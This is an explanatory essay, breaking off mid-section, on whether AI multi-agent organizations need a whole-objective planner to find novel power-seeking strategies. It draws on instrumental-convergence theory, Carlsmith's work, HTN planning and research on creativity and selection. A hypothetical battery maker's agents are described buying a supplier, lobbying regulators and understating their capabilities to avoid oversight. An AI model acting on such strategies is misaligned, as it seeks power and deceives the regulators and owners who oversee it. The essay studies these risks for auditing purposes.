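# Whether new power-seeking strategies require a planner that models the whole objective

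## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, works out a plan and carries it out, correcting the plan as results come in. Developers also combine agents into larger systems in which each agent has its own job, like the departments of a company. Such a system may gain money, assets and influence, as companies do, even though each agent does only its own job. It is an open question how much a system can gain this way, and whether it could find ways of gaining power that nobody would have predicted from the list of jobs.

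An organization's *whole objective* is the result it exists to produce, such as long-run profit, and *decomposition* is the splitting of that objective into subtasks for separate units. One partly reassuring answer is that decomposition can reproduce only *routine moves*, which are widely known steps that one unit can take alone, such as holding spare capacity or keeping a backup. A *creative strategy* is a way of gaining power that no unit's instructions or stored methods contain. The strategies at issue are acquiring suppliers, lobbying regulators and hiding capabilities. On this view, a creative strategy requires a *whole-objective planner*, a component that represents the whole objective and compares plans by their expected effect on it. No single paper appears to state the claim in just this form, and its parts come from separate work on power-seeking, groups of agents and creativity.

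If the claim holds, auditors of an AI-run organization can look for the planner and expect only familiar strategies if they don't find one. An auditor who finds only competent specialists has ruled out little if the claim is false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for populations of agents that show goals or capabilities no single agent possesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats a group's emergent goals as a way of modelling what the group is after, whatever its abilities. The claim about planners concerns capabilities rather than goals, since it is about whether a divided organization can find a new strategy at all.

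### A battery maker run by five agents

A hypothetical company makes electric vehicle batteries and has an AI agent in each operating role. Its owners want long-run profit, but they have given each agent a narrower target.

| Agent | Job | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys lithium, graphite and other inputs | Price paid; deliveries on time |
| Production | Runs the plant | Uptime, the share of time the line is running |
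| Finance | Manages cash and makes large payments | Cash reserve; cost of borrowing |
| Compliance | Files reports with regulators | Filings on time and in order |
| Testing | Measures what the firm's products and systems can do | Accuracy of the measurements |

Each agent may have *local competence*, meaning it is very good at its own task by its own measure. An agent may also be a *local planner*, meaning it plans ahead for its own subgoal, as production does when it draws up a maintenance calendar for the year. A local planner still does not compare plans by their effect on profit.

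### Instrumental convergence and the dispute over it

The usual reason to expect a goal-directed system to gather power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources; later writers added keeping one's options open. A cash reserve helps the battery maker whether its owners want profit, market share or cheap batteries for everyone, so someone who didn't know their aims could still guess that the firm would be better off with one.

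Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives the agent more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other's set and at least one more. Tarsney assumes we know almost nothing about the agent's final goals, as if they were drawn at random, and proves that an agent offered both situations is more likely than not to choose the one that gives it more power. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent chooses the situation with the larger set with probability 1.

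The theorem does not cover choices that open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do. One of Tarsney's examples has four possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out one outcome and face equal odds on the other three. In situation B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers A, because its expected value is 1 there and 5/6 in B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers B, because its expected value is 1/2 there and 1/3 in A. Predicting which situation an agent will seek therefore requires some knowledge of its goals. Tarsney concludes that the thesis about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and uses up resources. It may predict more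 about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A battery maker with rivals and regulators is in the first situation.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges a different part of the argument. He distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that the agent will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, formal and informal, do not establish the strongest claim. Even *The Veto Variable*, which builds on the thesis, concedes that direction without magnitude gives "an incentive,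 not a prediction".

The claim about decomposition depends on the step from a strategy being useful to an agent pursuing it, not on the catastrophic version, since buying a lithium refinery is a long way from disempowering humanity. A divided firm differs from the agents in this literature at that step. Tarsney's agent is a whole-objective planner by construction, because it has a single utility function and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. In the battery maker, a refinery could be very useful to the firm without being a factor in any agent's choices, so a proof about unified agents does not carry over to the firm.

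### Where routine moves come from

The production agent shows how a unit arrives at a routine move. Suppose its line depends on one coating machine that is out of order on 5 days in 100. The agent looks for ways to raise uptime, and the standard one is to add a second machine. If the two machines fail independently and either can keep the line going, both are down on 0.25 per cent of days (0.05 × 0.05), and uptime rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent. The same reasoning favours stocking spare parts and keeping a backup copy of the control software. Production never needs to know the firm's profit. Finance, whose targets include a cash reserve, builds up cash, and procurement, which needs deliveries on time, signs a second graphite supplier. The firm ends up with more assets and is harder to disrupt, much as one would expect from instrumental convergence, although no agent had to reason about the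 firm.

These steps are easy because a single unit can take each one on its own authority and soon see the gain on its own measure. Buying a lithium refinery is harder. Procurement would have to pick the target, finance pay for it, and compliance clear the purchase with the competition authority. The cash reserve would drop on the day of payment, while the gain, cheaper lithium or a rival cut off from supply, would come years later, if at all. The gain also depends on outsiders, since the rival may sign with a different refinery or the authority may forbid the deal.

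Lobbying presents the same difficulty. A campaign to loosen a safety rule costs money now and does not raise compliance's score, which counts filings. Production would benefit from fewer stoppages, but only if the campaign persuaded officials. Hiding capabilities is similar. Suppose regulators would tighten their oversight of any plant whose agents can redesign a battery without human engineers. The firm would then gain from a report that understates what its agents can do, but only if inspectors believed it. The report would lower testing's score, which depends on accuracy.

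None of this proves that such strategies require a planner. The line is also not sharp, because a procurement department with a large enough budget might buy a small supplier just to secure its deliveries, and because the evidence differs from one strategy to the next. A firm without a planner would have the most trouble finding a chain of steps whose early steps benefit no unit. A simple example with invented numbers is enough to show what finding such a chain would take.

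### What it takes to model an objective

The phrase "models the whole objective" covers several abilities, and a system can have any one of them without the others. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith says an AI system can seek power in the way that worries safety researchers only if its behaviour comes from making plans and evaluating them by criteria, using models of the world good enough to reveal the benefits of power. The battery maker would therefore need to know the goal, know what causes what, and compare plans.

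The owners could easily tell every agent the goal by writing "maximize long-run profit" into its instructions. Compliance would then know the goal but still not know whether a looser rule on solvents would raise profit by a tenth or not at all. The firm's accounts are a more extreme example, since they measure profit to the cent but produce no plans.

Causal knowledge can likewise exist without the goal. A procurement department may have an excellent model of how lithium prices respond to a new mine and use it only to time its purchases. Comparing plans is a separate ability from both. A scheduling program can use the same procedure to rank ten thousand maintenance calendars by any score its operators supply. It can rank them by uptime, or by profit if it also has a model of how each calendar affects profit.

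Even a system with all of these abilities may never use them. Carlsmith distinguishes being able to plan from being driven by planning, since a language model may be capable of some planning without producing its output through a planning process. The system's search may also leave out the relevant option, or its planning horizon may be too short. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to hack into extra computing power, however useful that would be. Similarly, an agent whose score resets every quarter has little reason to favour a refinery that brings no benefit until year four.

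It also matters where these abilities are located. In the battery maker, the goal might be explicit only in finance's accounts, the causal knowledge might be spread across five agents, and the comparison might happen through budget rounds that no agent oversees. Whether such a firm contains a planner depends partly on how "planner" is defined. Carlsmith suggests that breaking agency into more modular pieces might make AI agents safer, but adds that his analysis still applies to an agent as a whole if its parts are modular. An earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), counts a system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. That definition is sensible for an essay on takeover, but it can't be evidence that power-gaining strategies need a planner, because it assumes one. The same problem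 affects any definition that counts whatever produces a creative strategy as a planner. The claim is worth testing only if it means that these strategies require one identifiable component that brings together the goal, the causal knowledge and the comparison.

### New to whom?

"Novel", like "models", can mean several things. A strategy may be new to this organization, new to the world, or outside every unit's *repertoire*, the set of actions and methods available to the units before any search begins. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes the first two senses for human ideas. She calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who generated it, and H-creative, for "historical", if nobody else has had it before either. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read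 *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it four centuries earlier.

Like the girl, a battery maker that buys its first refinery is doing something new to it but not new in history. Manufacturers have been buying their suppliers for well over a century, and lobbying and concealment are at least as old. If "novel" meant new in history, the claim would be easier to defend but of little practical use, because regulators have as much reason to worry about old strategies as new ones. If it meant only new to this firm, the second coating machine would count as novel, and that alone would make the claim false.

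Another of Boden's distinctions helps clarify the remaining term, the repertoire. In *Précis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) separates unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas from ideas that, relative to a given way of thinking, "could not have been generated before". The rules of grammar already allow English sentences that nobody has ever uttered. By contrast, chemists who assumed that every organic molecule was an open string of carbon atoms could not arrive at the benzene ring until August Kekulé changed that assumption. Boden treats this distinction as independent of whether an idea is new to one person or to history.

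The refinery purchase looks more like the sentence, because it is an unfamiliar combination of steps the units can already take. Procurement can negotiate, finance can pay, and compliance can file with the authorities, even if no unit has the whole purchase stored as a method. Lobbying would be more like benzene if no agent could contact an official, because someone would first have to add a new kind of action. The claim that decomposed systems cannot produce new combinations is much stronger than the claim that they cannot go beyond the combinations their actions allow.

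Creative strategies are even harder to identify in agents built on large language models. Thorstad says the training data of these models covers nearly all areas of human knowledge, and that includes much about how companies buy suppliers and lobby legislators. If an agent's repertoire includes everything it could describe on request, hardly any strategy counts as creative. It seems better to include only the strategies that the agent's instructions and working methods would lead it to use, and to treat the others it could describe as material for new ones.

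With so much raw material available, coming up with an idea is the smaller part of the problem. Boden argued that a computer can produce new combinations of stored concepts "till kingdom come", but that it is hard to generate and prune them so that many are worth having. In a firm, an *evaluator* does the pruning. An evaluator is anything that scores results and so determines what the firm keeps, such as a test, a budget rule or a market.

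### Four positions

People disagree about what can find new power-seeking strategies and discard the poor ones. The claim is that only a component that knows the whole goal and compares plans by it can find strategies that span several units, bring benefits late and depend on outsiders. A second view is that search over compositions, which means trying new combinations of existing actions and keeping those that score well, can do this without a planner. A third is that planning is necessary but local planners are enough, because a procurement agent that thinks only about lithium may still end up buying the refinery. A fourth is that an organization under pressure to find new strategies will eventually produce a whole-objective planner even if nobody designed one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts something close to this, with AI-run corporations settling into unified agents whose goals generally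 match those of their high-level managing agents.

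## The case that new strategies need a planner with the whole goal

A job is easiest to split into parts when somebody already knows how to do it. A car maker can spread assembly over a hundred stations because its engineers have worked out how to build the car. The case for the planner generalizes from examples like this. If every division of labour follows a known way of reaching the goal, a new way has to come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is a component that represents the goal and can work out what would serve it. Researchers in automated planning, AI safety and business strategy have each contributed part of this argument, mostly in work on other subjects.

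### Plans that come from stored methods

*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning is a technique in which a computer plans by dividing tasks. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau gave it a formal basis in 1994. Primitive tasks are actions an agent can carry out directly, such as sending an order. Compound tasks, such as securing a year's supply of lithium, are too large for that, so the planner has a stock of *methods*. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a method as a compound task paired with a network of tasks that can replace it. The network can constrain the order of these tasks, for example by requiring a firm to agree a price before it pays.

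As *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains, the planner picks a compound task, chooses a method that applies to it and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. Some of these may be compound too, so the planner repeats the process until only primitive tasks remain. If the agent can execute those in an order that meets all the constraints, the planner has found a plan.

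Suppose the battery maker's procurement agent has one method for "secure lithium", which is to choose a supplier, agree terms and pay. It has three methods for choosing a supplier (the lowest quote, the fastest delivery or last year's supplier) and two for agreeing terms (a one-year contract or a single purchase). If each of these options is one action, and so is paying, the agent can produce six plans (3 × 2), none of which involves buying a refinery. Suppose the firm as a whole can also make an offer for a company, raise a loan, notify the competition authority and take over shares. The ten actions can then form 10,000 four-step sequences, counting repeats. One of these is the refinery purchase, but none of the agent's methods can produce it.

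*HDDL* (2019), which defines a language for describing such problems, makes the restriction explicit by stating that a compound task serves to refer to "a pre-defined mapping to one or more task networks". An HTN planner therefore returns only plans that follow from its stored methods. An organization that divided its work the same way could use only strategies that its designers had, in some sense, already built into it.

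The words "in some sense" matter because familiar parts can be combined in new ways. A firm with twenty compound tasks and three methods for each can produce about 3.5 billion plans (3^20). Nobody will have read them all, and some may give the firm power in ways its designers never considered. Such a plan would be new in the same way as Boden's grammatical sentence that nobody has uttered before.

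Researchers have also loosened the restriction with *task insertion*, which lets a planner add actions that no method calls for. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) builds on this variant. If "pay" requires cash and the firm is short, the planner can insert a loan. The planner is then limited by the available actions rather than the stored methods, so it could also insert the refinery purchase. But insertion gives it no reason to do so. It adds a loan because the existing plan fails without one, whereas a plan to sign a supply contract works without a refinery. Something would have to compare the two plans and favour the one whose benefits come later and partly to other units.

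The argument from repertoire applies fully only to systems with a fixed stock of methods. An agent built on a language model can write a new breakdown of each job into smaller tasks, so its limit depends on where good breakdowns come from.

### A million steps with the strategy supplied

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) might seem to show that agents with very small tasks can manage without a planner. It used language-model agents to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20-disk version took 1,048,575. Each agent received the previous move and the current position, made one move, and passed that move and the new position to the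 next agent.

Even a small error rate ruins a chain of that length. The system therefore put each step to several agents and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. If each agent is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

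(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each vote has a 0.999 probability of being correct, requiring a two-vote margin at every step gives a 35 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without error. A three-vote margin raises that chance to 99.9 per cent. The researchers used a three-vote margin and the run had no errors, though one step took 18 rounds of voting.

Every prompt contained the solution, so the agents did not have to find it. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the agent was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this procedure deliberately, to separate *execution*, or following a plan, from *insight*, or coming up with ideas, plans and strategies. The experiment shows that one-move agents can execute a very long plan reliably. The researchers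 left the question of whether such agents could invent one for later work. *LEAD* (2026) tested similar agents on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places, and its prompts also included solution strategies.

Every prompt in the million-step run also stated the goal of the puzzle, but the procedure doesn't use it. An agent can choose the right move from the previous move and the current position alone. People did the planning before the run, when they worked out the procedure. This fits the view that a strategy needs a planner, but it also means the planner need not belong to the organization. The battery maker's agents could carry out a takeover in the same way if a consultant's report set out the steps. A language model's training data could also supply the steps, at least for well-known problems. Meyerson and colleagues mention that language models most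 often suggest this same procedure when nobody gives them one.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing insight. Decomposition agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers. Other agents voted on the proposed splits, and the process repeated on each part down to a fixed depth. Once the researchers required enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. The agents chose the splits themselves, but school textbooks already contain ways of breaking up a multiplication, and the first decomposition agent received the whole problem.

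There are practical reasons to keep agents this narrow. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of a reliable run grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. They also expect a safety benefit, since developers can more easily audit and contain an agent with a limited view of the world. The approach would be limited if some important problems can't be broken into such small steps, or if finding the breakdown would take too much computation. They call whether such problems exist a central question.

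### Can many short-lived agents have an insight?

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about much the same question in 2018. Christiano had proposed building a capable AI system out of many weaker agents, each working on a small piece of a question. Developers would train a new model to imitate the whole group, and copies of that model would form the next group. He hoped the system could become more capable this way while remaining as trustworthy as the original agents.

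Yudkowsky asked how such a group could discover something that none of its members had the background to understand. He imagined agents that run for only one day. Each starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a long series of these agents would invent Hessian-free optimization.

Hessian-free optimization is a way to train a neural network, that is, to adjust its parameters to reduce its error. The slope of the error with respect to each parameter shows which way to adjust it, and the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes, helps to decide how far. The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives for every pair of parameters, so it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free optimization avoids building this table. It calculates the slopes g at the current settings θ and again a tiny distance ε away in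 some direction v, then uses (g(θ + εv) − g(θ))/ε to estimate how the slopes change in that direction. A series of such estimates is enough to choose a good step.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no everyday equivalent. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he saw no obvious metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if there were one, he thought, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. An agent that stops at the end of the day can leave notes, but its successor has only a day to understand them.

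Yudkowsky thought the group could succeed, but only by doing something like running a mind that none of its members understood. People who follow written rules can together carry out any computer program by hand, including, in principle, one far more intelligent than they are. If the same holds for business strategies, a new strategy does need a planner, but the planner may exist only in the group as a whole, and an auditor who inspected the agents one by one would miss it. Nate Soares has made a related objection to dividing AI into separate services.

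Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and that experiments should settle it. He proposed finding simple, concrete tasks on which they expected different results, then testing them. Inventing Hessian-free optimization couldn't be one of these tasks, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Christiano expected to manage tasks that looked harder to him, but he first wanted to know what Yudkowsky would count as hard.

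In related discussions, Christiano gave reasons for his optimism. He argued that a group can replace a flash of insight with a search, in which some agents propose many solutions and others evaluate them. Evaluation then becomes the hard part, but that task may also be divisible. He also argued that people can divide among themselves any knowledge they can state formally, because intuition there serves to reach faster what formal steps would also reach. Critics doubted that this would work for research, where a newcomer might spend a week absorbing what others had done and have no time left to add anything.

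Christiano conceded that some skills cannot be divided among several people. A person who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to use that knowledge only by translating, so a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence will translate worse. Some business skills are probably similar. A lobbyist's sense of what a minister will accept comes from years of meetings, and she may be unable to write it down. This is a reason to give the whole lobbying job to one person, but she can do it well without knowing anything about the firm's profit. Skills like these therefore support using capable specialists at least as much as they support using a planner with the whole objective.

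Developers who want new results sometimes centralize the planning. *QED* (2026) presents a multi-agent system for proving open problems in mathematics. In its mode for harder problems, a decomposer agent breaks the entire proof into intermediate claims and records how they depend on each other. A second agent writes the proof from that plan, and verifiers check both the mathematics and whether the proof follows the plan. When an attempt fails, a regulator agent decides whether the fault lies in the execution, the plan or the whole approach, and the decomposer receives the reasons before it tries again. The designers added this mode because proof plans had been unstable, which is some evidence that a component that works from the whole problem helps with new work. It is weak evidence that such a component is necessary, because the system also relies on trying plans and rejecting the ones that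 fail, which might account for much of its success.

### Opportunities that ordinary feedback does not reveal

The management scholar Gavetti (2012), in *Toward a Behavioral Theory of Strategy*, argues that superior business opportunities are "cognitively distant", meaning that they rarely fit common ways of thinking. He reasons that if an opportunity is easy to recognize and act on, many firms will pursue it and compete the profit away. The opportunities that last are those that managers across an industry tend to miss, so a firm can outperform its rivals if its leaders overcome these shared blind spots.

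In *The Psychology of Strategy*, from the Tuck School of Business, Gavetti objects to the presumption that people learn well step by step from nearby feedback but fail whenever they try to foresee something further off. If that were true, someone like Charlie Merrill, the co-founder of Merrill Lynch, could only have been lucky to find an innovation that changed his industry. Merrill, who had also financed chain stores, built a brokerage for ordinary savers when most brokers served the rich.

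The same reasoning applies to a divided firm. Procurement learns from prices and deliveries, and production learns from uptime. This feedback improves what each agent already does, but it contains little information about businesses the firm has never entered. Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argue that a new strategy starts from a causal theory, a belief about how some change would create value that others have overlooked. The battery maker has no special interest in a lithium refinery until someone suspects that a shortage of refining capacity will soon limit battery production. It is then clear which facts to collect and which companies to appraise. Such a theory connects knowledge from several units to the whole firm's profit, which is close to what a whole-objective planner does.

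Sidney Winter, a professor of management at Wharton, replied to Gavetti the same year in *Purpose and Progress in the Theory of Strategy*. He found valuable insights in the proposal about how leaders think when they are trying for big wins, but thought it less helpful for understanding how firms actually succeed, partly because it underestimates serendipity and context. That is a serious problem for using Gavetti to show that a planner is necessary, because if some firms found their best strategies by luck or were pushed into them by circumstances, foresight is only one of the routes. Merrill's success cannot settle the matter either, since looking only at him leaves out everyone who had an equally bold theory and went bankrupt.

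Gavetti's argument is also about opportunities that competitors miss, but a strategy can add to a firm's power even when it is easy to think of. Most managers could come up with buying a supplier or lobbying against a rule, and so could most language models. A divided firm would think of these moves too, but no unit would have a good reason to act on them.

### Carlsmith's two conditions

A whole-objective planner has that reason, because it acts on whatever it expects to serve the goal. This is why planning is so prominent in the literature on power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers only highly capable systems that meet two further conditions. The first is *agentic planning*: the system uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. The second is *strategic awareness*: the system's models represent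 with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, meets only the first condition, because its model covers only the board.

The two conditions come from the argument for instrumental convergence, which applies only to a system that responds to how useful power is. Planning is the most obvious way for a system to do that.

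None of this proves that other systems cannot seek power. Carlsmith says that he is concerned with "a very specific type of worry" and that there are many other ways to be worried about AI. His argument applies only to systems that meet his conditions, and other systems might gain power by some other route. He also sketches an argument that doesn't require planning. If a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we can expect that behaviour to carry over to a new case in which power would help, then it is reasonable to expect the system to seek power there too. Carlsmith thinks this argument is stronger if it includes planning, and weaker if the system's developers selected against any power-seeking that they could observe.

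Carlsmith is also wary of claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI systems that do X will need Y." His impression is that they have a poor track record. When he wrote, it was unclear whether the AI systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft were planning at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. The same caution applies to acquiring a supplier, which people also do by planning.

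The claim is easiest to defend if the planner can be a combination of systems, even when no single one has the whole goal. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will lead to high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into subtasks for further systems. None of the four needs to be trying to maximize earnings within the law, but together they plan for that. Carlsmith points out that somebody designed the parts to produce this planning.

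This arrangement could produce a new strategy even though no single component combines the goal, the causal knowledge and the comparison of plans. It therefore counts against the strict version of the claim, which says that one identifiable component must combine all three. It is consistent with a looser version, because it still depends on a forecast of each plan's effect on the whole objective. At the battery maker, a financial model might provide this forecast by estimating the profit from any proposal another agent submits. An auditor who accepted the looser version would look for such forecasts and find out which decisions depend on them.

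The looser version is most plausible for moves that are hard for a firm to try out first. Carlsmith considers planning especially powerful in complex and novel environments that offer few opportunities for trial and error. For example, a firm can test a thousand maintenance schedules in a simulation, but it can't buy forty refineries to see which purchase raises its profit.

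## The case that search and selection can replace the planner

Work in psychology, biology, economics and computer science suggests that a process can find a new strategy without foresight, provided it tries many things and keeps the ones that work. For example, forty firms might each buy a refinery, which is more purchases than one firm could make to see which raises its profit. If the firms that chose badly go bankrupt, the survivors will own good refineries even if none of them knew how to choose.

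### Vary, score, keep, repeat

Suppose the battery maker had fifty plants, each run by its own set of agents. Every month, a simple program randomly changes one operating rule in each plant, such as how much graphite to stock or which bills to pay first. At the end of the month, it looks up each plant's profit and replaces the rules of the ten least profitable plants with those of the ten most profitable. After some years, the plants may share a set of rules that nobody designed or can explain. The program never predicts what a change will do, but each round builds on the successes of earlier ones.

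The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all gains in knowledge, including creative ideas, come from a process of this kind, which he called blind variation and selective retention. It needs a source of variation, a consistent criterion for selecting among the variants, and a way to preserve and copy the selected ones. Variation is "blind" if it is produced without advance knowledge of which variants will succeed, but it need not be random. On his account, someone who seems to foresee a solution has tried many possibilities in imagination and discarded most of them. Planning would then also be a search, run on a model of the world.

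The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms in 1950. He thought the future was often too uncertain for managers to know which choice would maximize profit. Economists could still explain which firms survive, because firms survive by making a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have travellers on it later, without assuming that any of them planned the route. Alchian added that managers copy successful rivals, which spreads a good method faster than bankruptcy alone would.

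If only battery makers that own refineries can get lithium, an observer could predict that the surviving firms will own refineries. But competition can select for refinery ownership only if some battery maker buys a refinery, for whatever reason.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called what such processes produce "competence without comprehension". He compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which it can closely resemble. Gaudí worked from drawings and had a purpose, while termites have neither and respond only to what is near them. A termite colony is therefore much like a firm made up of narrow specialists, except that the termites are not inventing anything. They carry out behaviour that natural selection shaped over millions of years, much as the agents in the million-step puzzle carried out a procedure that somebody else had worked out. Termites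 are evidence that selection can produce a design without a planner, but not that a colony can come up with a new design when it needs one.

### A wheel that became faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could set at any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements (12⁴). Two things determine its speed. The wheel picks up speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia, or resistance to being spun. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is towards the top and right. There is a trade-off between the two, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of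 mass also raises the moment of inertia.

The participants were French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, most of the way to the maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so predictions did not improve as the wheels got faster.

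In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of what makes the wheel fast, and speed rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Those who read only about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and afterwards did worse on the questions about the centre of mass. The incomplete theory narrowed their search, and a planner with a poor model of its market could narrow a firm's search in the same way, by ruling out options that somebody trying things at random might have found.

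In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History praised the experiment but said that the students' "imperfect" understanding is not the same as none. He pointed out that they had avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed, so their variation was not blind. Boyd still thought the evidence favoured accumulated culture over individual insight. He cited an earlier experiment with Derex in which participants built virtual totem poles with tools they first had to make. People who could learn from others had a greater advantage when the task was more complicated.

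A team led by François Osiurak objected to the test in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Each question had three possible answers, and one, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have missed about a third of the questions for that reason alone. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a further experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. They argue that people reconstruct a technique by reasoning about how it works, rather than copying it blindly.

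A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment with 90 people in 18 chains. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to wheel speed. However, the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. The group concluded that the test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

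These replies weaken the claim that understanding stood still. They do not show that understanding caused the improvement, since people who build faster wheels may learn more about wheels by doing so. A rising score also does not show that an accurate theory is necessary. Understanding may matter more when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works will often be unable to adapt it when the old materials run out or the tools have to serve a new purpose. A firm that stumbled on a good way to buy lithium might also struggle to adapt it if the law changed.

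Every student in the wheel experiment knew that the aim was a fast wheel, and Derex and colleagues paid them partly by speed. Nobody disputes this, and it is the experiment's most important feature for the question about planners. The experiment suggests that an organization could do without much causal knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that an organization could do without the goal. Each student also controlled the whole wheel, whereas the battery maker divides the work. A closer test would give each spoke to a different person and score each person on something other than the speed of the wheel.

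### Reaching an exit without aiming for it

In computer science, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the score. In work published in 2011, they used an evolutionary algorithm to design neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm starts with simple networks, makes altered copies of the ones that score well, and gradually allows more complicated networks.

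One version scored each robot by how close it was to the exit when its time ran out. The other, called *novelty search*, ignored the exit and scored each robot by how far it had finished from where other robots had finished. If x is a robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest positions that other robots reached, its novelty is the average distance

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

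In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends came close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit to reach it. The version that rewarded closeness to the exit solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and picking networks at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, after about 35,000 trials on average. In the easier maze, novelty search and the version that rewarded closeness both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials and the other about 56,000.

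This result is evidence against the view that finding a new solution always requires pursuing it. But Lehman and Stanley compared their method with a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, which is not the same as planning a route there. They did not test it against a planner with a map, which would have avoided the dead ends. The result also depended on how they defined novelty and on the maze being enclosed. Robots earned novelty by finishing in new places, and the exit was one of those places. When novelty was instead defined by distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. When two outer walls were removed and robots could wander into empty space, it succeeded in 5 of 100, about as badly as the version that rewarded closeness.

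Novelty search does not aim for the maze exit, but somebody still has to check whether a robot has reached it, or the search would continue past the solution. Similarly, a firm that tried new things only because they were new might well buy a refinery eventually, but it would still need a way to tell that the refinery was worth keeping, and it would have to pay for everything else it tried.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

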